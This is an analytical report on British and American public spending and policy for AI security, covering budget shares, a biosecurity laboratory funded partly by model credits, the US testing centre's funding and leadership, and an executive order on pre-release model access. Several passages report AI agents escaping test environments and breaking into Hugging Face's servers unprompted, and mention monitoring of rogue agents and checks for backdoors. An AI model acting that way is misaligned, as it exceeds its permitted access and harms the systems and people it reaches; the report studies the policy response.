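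The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to improve the country's defences. The idea may have come from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its director said in May 2026 that it had drawn up a blueprint for a national defence capability built on agentic AI, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). Stan points out that the Treasury did not say when the new tools would be in use or how far they would act without human oversight. This was a significant omission, because agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and a defensive agent with access to the electricity grid could do serious harm if it misbehaved.

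The agentic unit comes closest to addressing the risk of losing control of AI. Two weeks before the Budget, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were already working on how to respond to incidents involving agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The unit is to monitor rogue agents and respond to them, so it would start work once something had gone wrong. Koopman's account doesn't mention any right for the unit to inspect a developer's internal tests, where the summer's incidents began.

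### How much the percentages show

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 and capital budgets until 2029/30. Departments probably still had most of the £2 billion to spend when Healey announced his additions. The 67% therefore describes the latest increase rather than the whole of British AI spending. The share changes a good deal with what one counts:

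| Money counted | Security | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan money of 2025 | £240m | £2,000m | 12% |
| Package of 24 October 2026 | £415m | £621m | 67% |
| The same package with the Budget-day additions | £479m | £685m | 70% |
| Both years, with the Budget-day additions | £719m | £2,685m | 27% |
| Both years and the £1.9 billion for digital projects | £719m | £4,585m | 16% |
| Both years and the Government Cyber Action Plan | £929m | £2,895m | 32% |

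The last row adds a plan, outside both packages, to protect the government's own systems. The plan is backed by more than £210 million, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. Much of the £1.9 billion has little to do with AI, so 16% is probably too low as a measure of AI spending. The 32% figure includes a good deal of ordinary cyber security. Of the six figures, 27% seems the fairest. It is more than double the 2025 share, but most of the money still goes to industry, computing and research.

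The 67% is some evidence of ministers' priorities, because with industry already funded for several years, they put most of the next sum into protection. But a second increment can look lopsided simply because it fills a gap left by the first. There had also been a change of prime minister and a series of alarming incidents, so the figures alone are not enough to identify the cause of the shift.

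The categories also overlap. The National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies, and counting that as industrial support would lower the October share from 67% to 63%. Conversely, the Sovereign AI Fund invested in Agon, a defence company that makes autonomous systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). That investment is national security spending labelled as industrial support, but it does little to reduce catastrophic AI risk and could conceivably add to it.

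A narrower count may be more useful for judging how seriously the government takes dangerous AI systems. Of the £479 million, £160 million is for the AI Security Institute and the agentic unit, which deal with the behaviour of AI systems. The other £319 million is for defences against disease and cyberattack. The £160 million is about 15% of the money over both years, and the share rises from 12% of the 2025 money to 23% of the itemised 2026 money.

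Comparisons between individual bodies are also uncertain. If the new investment and procurement money comes on top of Sovereign AI's original allowance, it could have as much as £620 million, compared with £360 million for the AI Security Institute. Most of the October lines have no published end date, which makes yearly comparisons unreliable. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to another spending review in 2027, so ministers may revise the sums before much of the money is spent.

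Some of the most valuable measures barely appear in the spending totals. The Budget introduced a British Data Centre Covenant, which gives operators of critical data centres priority connections to the electricity grid in return for commitments on jobs, water and local communities. Chapman (2026), in *UK Budget 2026*, notes that long waits for grid connections hold back data centre investment, so priority could be worth more to an operator than a grant. On security, ministers will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. A liability rule would cost the Treasury very little and might change companies' behaviour more than a £60 million programme.

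### Model credits for the biosecurity laboratory

OpenAI has promised the biosecurity laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Model credits are prepaid use of a company's AI. They can't pay for staff or laboratory equipment, and they probably cost the company less than their face value, because the price of using a model normally includes a margin.

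The laboratory could still gain a lot. Both companies offer "trusted" access to their models, OpenAI through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Models often refuse to answer general users' detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, so vetted access may matter more than the free computing. The credits also let the laboratory spend the government's £100 million on staff, equipment and experiments. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may provide its own models, and the British company Basecamp Research will share its biological models.

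It is less certain that the laboratory can use £200 million of credits. Spread over four years, they would come to £50 million a year, not far below the £60 million that the 2025 plan gave the entire AI Security Institute. A new organisation may take a long time to find that much useful work for the models. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the government had not named a director, site or start date, or specified a period for its own £100 million. If the credits expired before the laboratory was fully staffed, they would be worth much less than £200 million to it.

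Dependence on donated credits is a reasonable worry. A laboratory tends to choose the models it can use for free, and its staff will build software and habits around them. When the credits run out, it will have to pay the full price or rebuild its tools. The companies could also restrict access before then, as the AI Security Institute had reason to fear in September. Two large donors and two further partners reduce this risk, and the laboratory could keep some open-weight models on its own machines as a fallback. A published contract with a minimum period of access would help more.

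The laboratory's reliance on donated computing also creates a conflict of interest, though a milder one than it would be at the AI Security Institute, because the laboratory will not be the official tester of its donors' models. Its remit includes biological risks that AI makes possible, so its scientists might well be the first to notice that one of these models gives dangerous help. They would then have to report a problem with a model from the company that supplies most of their computing. The laboratory should be free to publish such a finding, or at least to pass it to the institute without asking the donor.

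The arrangement fits poorly with the rest of the package, which HM Treasury presented partly as a way to reduce Britain's dependence on other countries. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in the same announcement. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the trade body UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" and said that nothing connected the government's various AI plans. UKAI has an interest in raising the alarm, since its members would benefit from more public money. But Britain has no obvious domestic substitute for the two American companies' best models, and refusing the credits would have left the laboratory with weaker tools without making it more independent in any useful sense.

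Ministers also want these companies to invest in Britain. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister welcomed OpenAI's choice of Britain for its first permanent base outside the United States and Anthropic's plan to make room for 800 employees. A government that wants a company's jobs and uses its credits may hesitate to regulate it.

### Does security spending help adoption?

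HM Treasury argues that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. On this view, security spending does not compete with adoption spending, because protection gives investors confidence and encourages organisations to use AI.

The argument is strongest for cyber security. A hospital that connects an AI agent to patient records gives attackers a new way in, so its managers have good reason to wait until they trust their defences. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots using frontier AI have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that extending them will support longer-term AI adoption in the public sector. The pilots are themselves a form of adoption, since civil servants are learning to use advanced models on real systems, but they do not show that other departments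 or private companies adopted AI faster as a result.

The link between security spending and AI adoption is weak for biosecurity. An accountancy firm does not delay buying AI software because someone might build a biological virus. A disaster involving AI could turn the public against the technology and bring hurried restrictions, so preventing one would protect adoption in the long run. This argument is plausible, but it concerns a rare event, so adoption figures for the next few years could not confirm or refute it.

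The effect would not have to be large to justify the cost. Koopman reports that the Treasury, citing the OECD, expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, even the lower figure means about £12 billion of extra output after one year. The whole £479 million for security is about 4% of that. This makes the government's claim easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that security spending raises adoption at all. Much better evidence would be surveys showing that security concerns held firms back, and that this changed once the new programmes were running.

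Businesses may also have other obstacles in mind. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of Valliance, welcomed the focus on safety but told City AM that firms needed clearer guidance. UKAI pointed to a Google Cloud outage that it said had affected banks, businesses and courts. Neither the AI Security Institute's tests nor a biosecurity laboratory would solve those problems.

Justifying security spending by its contribution to growth has another drawback: research on losing control of AI may do nothing for adoption this decade, and a Treasury that judged it by that standard would have reason to cut it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave a stronger justification, calling public safety a "non-negotiable priority". He compared the present to the early factory age, when Parliament had passed laws to protect children but the state lacked the means to enforce them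 until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. Britain's position on frontier AI in late 2026 was closer to the reverse, since the government was paying for expert staff and new units but had yet to pass the law they might enforce.

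## The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre

The United States has its own public body for testing frontier models, which, like the British institute, relies on the developers' consent. It is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency that works mainly on measurement. It is several times smaller than the British institute, although most of the companies that both governments want to test are American. It has had three names in three years, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director.

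### Three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the same week as Sunak's institute and days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It was to write guidelines for testing advanced models, and run tests itself, to address risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release. That November, while still called the AI Safety Institute, it started a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, to study security risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

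Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, but in June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It dropped its concern with individual rights and took on two partly commercial tasks: comparing American AI with foreign rivals, and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies. Britain had dropped bias from its institute's work four months earlier, but its new name for the institute emphasised threats, while the American name emphasised industry.

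The two purposes can fit together quite well, though they would conflict if an American model got a bad result. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation which found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse than American models, and that agents built on them were much more likely to follow malicious instructions. These findings were useful to a bank deciding whether the models were safe to install, and also to the American firms selling alternatives.

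The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, and by 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change seems to be mostly one of vocabulary. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press investigation. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now lists a July 2025 executive order on exporting the "American AI Technology Stack" as "The American SI Stack". NIST has retitled its general web page on AI in the same way.

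The website does describe a purpose, though. It says America is in a race for super intelligence, and that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards. The centre's first name described a problem to study, while its third has "advancing innovation" near the front and doesn't include "safety" or "security".

### Tasks in the AI Action Plan

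The centre's most detailed set of tasks comes from the second period, in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan recommends actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and gives the centre a role in many of them.

| Task | Centre's role | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models, together with their developers, for cyber risks and help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | Lead | Security |
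| Look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in rivals' AI systems | Lead | Security |
| Compare US and rival systems and track the use of foreign AI | Lead | Market leadership, partly security |
| Check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Lead | Political values and market leadership |
| Keep national security tests up to date | Partner of security agencies and research institutions | Security |
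| Support research on understanding and controlling AI systems | Partner; the defence research agency DARPA leads | Security |
| Help critical infrastructure operators share information about AI threats | Partner; the Department of Homeland Security leads | Security |
| Help federal agencies evaluate AI for their own work | Shared with the rest of NIST | Adoption |

Counted this way, most of the tasks concern security. The first is close to the British institute's work, and the research on control directly concerns the danger that people might lose control of advanced systems. On paper, the centre has a security focus within a strategy that aims overall for American dominance of the AI market. But the plan provided no money, which only Congress can appropriate, and gave the centre no power to make companies share their models.

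NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* starts with the economic case for a larger centre, saying that it would speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It then names cyber, chemical and biological threats and vulnerabilities in Chinese frontier models, but not loss of control. That omission was understandable in the spring of 2026, a few months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the named threats do not cover the kind of incident that has since alarmed Congress most.

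The order of the sentences may only reflect an agency facing large cuts describing its work in terms that the president likes, but it could still affect what the centre does. With around $10 million a year, the centre cannot carry out every task in the table thoroughly. Reporting the weaknesses of a Chinese model is politically safe in Washington, while doing the same for an American model may annoy a company whose cooperation the centre needs and officials who have promised to help that company win.

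### A minimum for NIST and a maximum for the centre

The money for fiscal 2026 came through a spending law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Federal Budget IQ reports that the accompanying explanatory statement provides at least $55 million for AI work at NIST and "up to $10,000,000" for the centre to expand that work. Because "up to" sets no minimum, NIST could have complied without giving the centre any money.

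The $10 million appears to be part of the $55 million. Twenty-six organisations read the passage that way in a letter to Congress published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). NIST's accounts also put all its AI work for the year at $56 million, less than the $65 million the two sums would total if they were separate. More than four fifths of NIST's AI money therefore goes to other work, such as general standards and measurement research.

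The centre had somewhat more protection than "up to" implies. Federal Budget IQ notes that the law requires the agencies to follow the explanatory statement and to submit spending plans within 45 days. They also need the appropriations committees' approval before they cut a programme that the statement lists. An agency that gave the centre nothing would therefore have had to explain the decision to the committees that write its next budget.

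NIST gives the centre's existing base as $11 million, slightly more than the ceiling in the statement. NIST does not explain the difference, which could come from rounding or from a small amount drawn from its other AI funds. Either figure would fund a small organisation. NIST lists salaries of $143,913 and $169,279 for new senior scientists at the centre, so fifty people at the lower rate would cost $7.2 million before pensions, health insurance or any computing.

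NIST may also have trouble spending AI money quickly, so extra funding might take time to produce more tests. In fiscal 2025 it had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million, with the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in 81 posts. It planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, which is more than that year's appropriation. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and 2025 was a year of upheaval across the federal government, so they don't prove that the centre itself was short of recruits.

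### The request for 2027

For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by 54%, from $1,847 million to $854 million, and more than doubling the centre's budget.

The 54% figure exaggerates the cut to NIST's own work. Of the $993 million reduction, $663 million was for projects that individual members of Congress had added to the 2026 law, usually for institutions in their own states and districts. Without those projects, the cut is 28%. Much of the remaining cut comes from ending the $175 million federal contribution to a programme that advises small manufacturers. NIST's laboratories would still face large cuts, with quantum research shrinking by 32% and biotechnology work by 35%.

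AI was the only programme for which NIST requested an increase, and all of it was for the centre. The budget submission adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation given in June, put the total at $28 million. The two figures use different baselines. NIST's total AI request of $73 million was $17 million above the amount Congress had voted for 2026, but $16 million above that amount after NIST had adjusted it for rising costs. The $27 million figure is the better one for the centre because the cost adjustment covers all of NIST's AI staff.

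NIST divided the new money between two purposes:

- $11 million for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, to establish what they can do, where they are vulnerable and how they might threaten national security
- $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values"

The first item is plainly security work, while the second is harder to classify. Publishing evaluations helps outsiders judge a model's risks, whatever the reason, but testing whether a model respects "American values" does little to show whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

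The 34 new posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two "senior cyber offense" specialists, who would presumably test how well models can attack computer systems. No job title mentions biology, although the request names biological threats. Two posts are for physical scientists, and the centre can borrow experts from other agencies, as intended in the Action Plan. Borrowing NIST's own biologists would be harder if Congress accepted the 35% cut to their programme.

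NIST also proposed that Congress measure the centre's success by the number of reports it published on frontier models. With the extra money, the centre would publish eight in 2027, ten in 2028 and twelve in each of the next three years. Without it, the centre would publish four or five a year. This was a public commitment that Congress could check, although a count of reports is a crude measure, since the centre could meet the target with thin reports and the most sensitive results may never be fit to publish. By August the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations.

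### What Congress did with the request

On 13 May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its version of the 2027 spending bill, which included $1.3 billion for NIST (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). A draft for the Senate committee included $1.1 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The House committee thus rejected the administration's plan to cut the agency's funding by half, and the Senate draft also proposed a smaller cut. Neither summary gives a figure for the centre.

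| | 2026 law | 2027 request | House committee | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST in total | $1,847m | $854m | $1,300m | about $1,100m |
| NIST without members' projects | $1,184m | $854m | $1,025m | no figure in summary |
| Laboratory programmes | $844m | $729m | $725m | no figure in summary |
| All AI work at NIST | $56m | $73m | no figure in summary | no figure in summary |
| The centre | up to $10m | $27m | no figure in summary | no figure in summary |

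The House committee added $446 million to the administration's request, but this would do little for the centre. The committee put $275 million into members' projects and restored the $175 million for small manufacturers. The laboratory programmes, which include the centre, would get about $4 million less than the administration had asked for. To give the centre its $27 million, NIST would have to cut its other laboratories slightly more than it had planned. An increase is possible, since the committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists AI among the technologies that the bill supports.

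The new fiscal year began on 1 October without a funding law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is a draft stamped 12 November, when staff were still preparing it for the committee's vote. In such cases, Congress usually passes a temporary measure that keeps agencies at roughly their old funding level and stops them from starting new programmes. ABC News' November figure of $10 million a year for the centre is consistent with this. More than three months after the Hugging Face attack, the request to enlarge the centre had produced no additional money.

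The centre did have supporters. In April, 26 organisations, ranging from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to the software company Workday, wrote to House appropriators to ask for "full resourcing" of the centre. They didn't name a sum, which made the letter easy to sign but also easy for Congress to set aside. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A company that wants more funding for the body that tests its models may want competent tests, but it may also prefer one friendly federal body to fifty state regulators.

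### A comparison with Britain

ABC News puts the centre's budget at about one eighth of its British counterpart's. The 2025 plan gave the AI Security Institute £60 million for 2026/27. At $1.33 to the pound, a round figure for illustration:

£60 million × 1.33 = $79.8 million, and $79.8 million ÷ $10 million = 8.

The ratio therefore appears to leave out the £120 million the British government added in October. If that money brings the institute to £100 million a year, the ratio rises to about thirteen to one. With the $27 million the administration requested, the centre would have a third of the institute's original budget and a fifth of the larger one.

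These ratios overstate the difference between the two countries' efforts. The British institute pays for outside research from its own budget, while the American government can also draw on expertise elsewhere, including the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories and the rest of NIST, which also works on measuring AI. But the centre is responsible under the Action Plan for leading the testing of frontier models, which companies release every few weeks. Other agencies' budgets help it only when those agencies can spare staff at the right time.

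### An office without a statute

The Commerce Department created the centre and can change it without congressional approval, as Lutnick did in 2025 when he renamed it and revised its tasks. A secretary could also close it, merge it with another office or restrict it to testing Chinese models. A statute establishes NIST, so its general authority to study and measure AI would survive, and the appropriations committees would expect to hear about any large change. Neither protection guarantees that a team for testing frontier models will exist next year.

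Uncertainty about the centre's future also weakens its position with companies. Before sharing an unreleased model, a developer has to decide whether it trusts the people who will handle it, and an agreement is worth less if the centre's purpose or leadership may soon change.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, closing the centre would normally take another act of Congress. The administration later changed the centre's name itself, replacing "standards and innovation" with super intelligence as the main subject.

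The bill's effect on the budget would be weaker, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's $20 million is twice the sum for 2026, but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment after conceding that nobody yet knew what the work would cost. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure and promised to settle the amount before the bill went further.

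Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The limit may matter as much as the money. A government body that can't match the companies' pay has to compete for specialists by hiring quickly and offering interesting work, and the limit would still apply even if a later Congress increased the centre's funding.

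Roll Call's account of the bill mentions no power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, no duty to publish results, and no rule about whom the director reports to. If the final text also omits these provisions, the law could keep the centre in existence for decades without ensuring that it has a director or publishes its reports.

The bill's prospects also depend on a wider framework drafted by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would combine the centre's legal basis with rules on frontier model safety and would override many state AI laws. Putting the centre into law had unanimous support in committee, but both parties are divided over overriding state laws. The wider bill might get the centre into law as part of a bargain, or delay it for as long as the dispute over state laws continues.

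### The director's chair and the White House

The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The first started in April and lost the job within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his resignation as leaving federal AI oversight without a permanent head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director. Raman was already running NIST, which had about 2,500 people and faced a large proposed cut. The vacancy opened in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, when a testing body might have been expected to be busiest.

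Officials outside NIST were also gaining a say in how the centre was run. In about April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

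The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts are compatible, since an informal reporting line may have come before the planned transfers or replaced them. Both rest largely on unnamed officials. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from outside advisers.

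Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political interference in decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons. They also worried that officials might soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work.

The centre was never very independent. Lutnick, a political appointee, had already given it the job of promoting American AI. Moving its leaders to the White House brings its test results closer to the president's staff, but political control already existed. The worry about the move is still reasonable, because at NIST the centre had an institutional habit of impartial measurement, which NIST's scientists have good professional reasons to defend. That habit will be harder to keep up if the senior people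 work somewhere else.

Others see an opportunity. A warning from a small office in a standards agency may take weeks to reach anyone who can act on it, if it does at all, while Kratsios and Cairncross can take it to the president's advisers the same day. The centre might also gain prominence and, with it, money. Britain's AI Security Institute received its additional £120 million three months after it moved to the Cabinet Office, though the summer's incidents explain that increase at least as well as the move does.

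Closer contact with the president's staff is more likely to bring the centre influence than money. The White House requested the centre's budget increase in the spring, before the reported transfers, and Congress still had not approved it by mid-November. Closer contact will not speed up that process much, but it could help in a crisis or when the centre needs another agency's classified expertise. Those advantages matter because the centre has no legal powers.

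Publication of the centre's reports gives outsiders the best chance of telling which reading is correct. The timing of the halt does not settle it. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, two months before news of the planned transfers, so the transfers cannot have caused the halt. But Kratsios and Cairncross may have helped run the centre since April. There are also innocent explanations, such as the lack of a director to approve reports, or a wish to keep dangerous details from attackers. Security concerns would justify cutting passages from a report but hardly publishing nothing, particularly when NIST had promised at least four reports in 2027 even without new money.

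The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal agency for road safety, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. The AI centre can't set such standards, so publishing results was its main way to pressure companies. In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not said how it will check that they comply. The centre would be the obvious body to do this, but if it didn't publish its results, the public would have to trust the companies and the government.

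The informality of the new arrangement also makes it hard to say who answers for the centre. The British government publicly announced its institute's move, and Burnham had the directors' warning published. In Washington, Raman is the acting director, Lutnick is the responsible secretary, and Kratsios and Cairncross receive reports. In October Trump gave a fifth official, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the task of coordinating AI policy across government. Congress can summon any of them, and the Senate confirms appointments to all five posts, so Congress can still oversee the centre despite its White House connection. The spending law for 2026 restricts how agencies may reorganise their work, and NIST formally notified the appropriations committees when it proposed a reorganisation that April, but an informal request to report to someone else may never produce such a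 notice.

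## US orders that assign frontier AI to security agencies

In June 2026, when the Commerce Department's centre was running on about $10 million a year, President Trump gave security agencies the leading role in examining the most capable AI models. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, addresses the danger these models pose to computer systems. On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum instructing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI more widely and quickly. Both documents bind federal officials rather than AI companies, and a later president could revoke them.

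The order is weaker than an earlier draft. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), Trump postponed the signing by about two weeks amid industry concerns about overregulation. The draft had given the government 90 days with each new model, but under the final text, it requests 30. Officials had become more worried about hacking since the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds software flaws quickly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

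### The duties in Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out nine duties, most of which fall to a few bodies. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the "Department of War"), intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House's budget office.

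| Deadline | Who must act | Who else they must involve | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named | Give priority to the cyber defence of national security systems |
| 2 July | Secretary of War | Nobody named | Do the same for the department's own systems |
| 2 July | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | OMB, national security adviser, national cyber director | Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems; expand AI defensive tools; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and others to get them |
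| 2 July | Treasury secretary | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | Form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs |
| 2 July | OMB | National cyber director, CISA | Check whether existing grant programmes have money for AI that detects flaws |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | Expand cyber security hiring through the US Tech Force |
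| 1 August | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, the president's science adviser, NIST | Build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold |
| 1 August | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same three | Design a voluntary framework for access to models before release |
| None | Attorney General | Nobody named | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers |

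The Commerce Department's role is limited to being consulted by the three lead agencies, through the director of NIST, on the test and the framework. Three of the duties are only to "prioritize" something, so it would be hard to prove that anyone had failed to do them. The clearinghouse and the access framework are more concrete, since an outsider can at least ask whether they exist.

### How a model becomes "covered"

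The duties concerning new models apply to "covered frontier models", which the order does not define. Officials decide which models qualify by running a classified test of their cyber abilities and comparing the results with a classified threshold. The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know exactly what standard its model has to meet.

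The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These would include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the model.

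Under the order, the 30-day window comes before the partners get access, though press reports usually describe it as coming before public release. Officials might therefore have a model for more than a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply.

Taking part is voluntary. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Seeing this happen to a competitor may make other developers feel less free to refuse.

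The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art capabilities" and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so the NSA seems to decide whether a model is covered but not to have sole charge of examining it.

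The framework excludes open-weight models. Excluding models that people have already downloaded makes sense, but the framework also excludes new ones, including those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that these are the models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled Chinese developers to take part, although NSPM-11 partly makes up for this by directing the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI.

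### Threats named and left out

Cyberattack is the only catastrophic threat that the order names clearly. The order covers attacks on military networks, civilian government and critical infrastructure, and the theft of American technology. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

On the day of the signing, staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, pointed to several of these gaps in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien. Theo Bearman recommended that the decision on which models are covered also consider biological, chemical and nuclear risks and a model's ability to speed up AI research by itself. Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and never intend to release.

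The NSA's cyber test would probably cover most of the models that worry biologists, because a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at hacking will often be strong in biology too. It could easily miss a specialised biological model that cannot hack. Even when the order covers a general-purpose model, it does not require anyone to use the 30 days for biological tests. The AI Action Plan had already made the Commerce centre the lead on testing for biological weapons risks, but the new access scheme was not designed primarily to address them.

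O'Brien's point about internal models became much more pressing after July's attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased research prototype. At the White House briefing on 4 August, officials still encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, it would restrict internal use for up to a month, but only near the end of development, when the company might already have been using the model for some time.

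The section on crime is also a poor fit for cases where AI agents break into a company's servers without being told to, as they did at Hugging Face. It covers anyone who uses AI to gain illegal access to a computer, or who employs AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose.

### Money and deadlines

The order provides no new money. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning with money that Congress has already given them or may give them later. The only cost the order assigns is for its own publication, which the Department of War must pay.

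The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027, and that it was unclear how agencies would pay for extra cyber security services to states and local authorities. OMB was asked only to look for money in existing grant programmes. Access to a powerful model is of limited use to a rural hospital with nobody to run it. Jam Kraprayoon, an expert quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, therefore wanted tools adapted to such organisations and technical staff to help install them, both of which cost money.

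The NSA is better placed because it already has technical staff and secure computers. It could probably build a classified benchmark without a new appropriation, though it would have to take people off other work. The shortage of people looks more serious elsewhere. The order told the personnel office to expand the US Tech Force, which had started in December 2025 and had hired ten employees by the time Trump signed the order.

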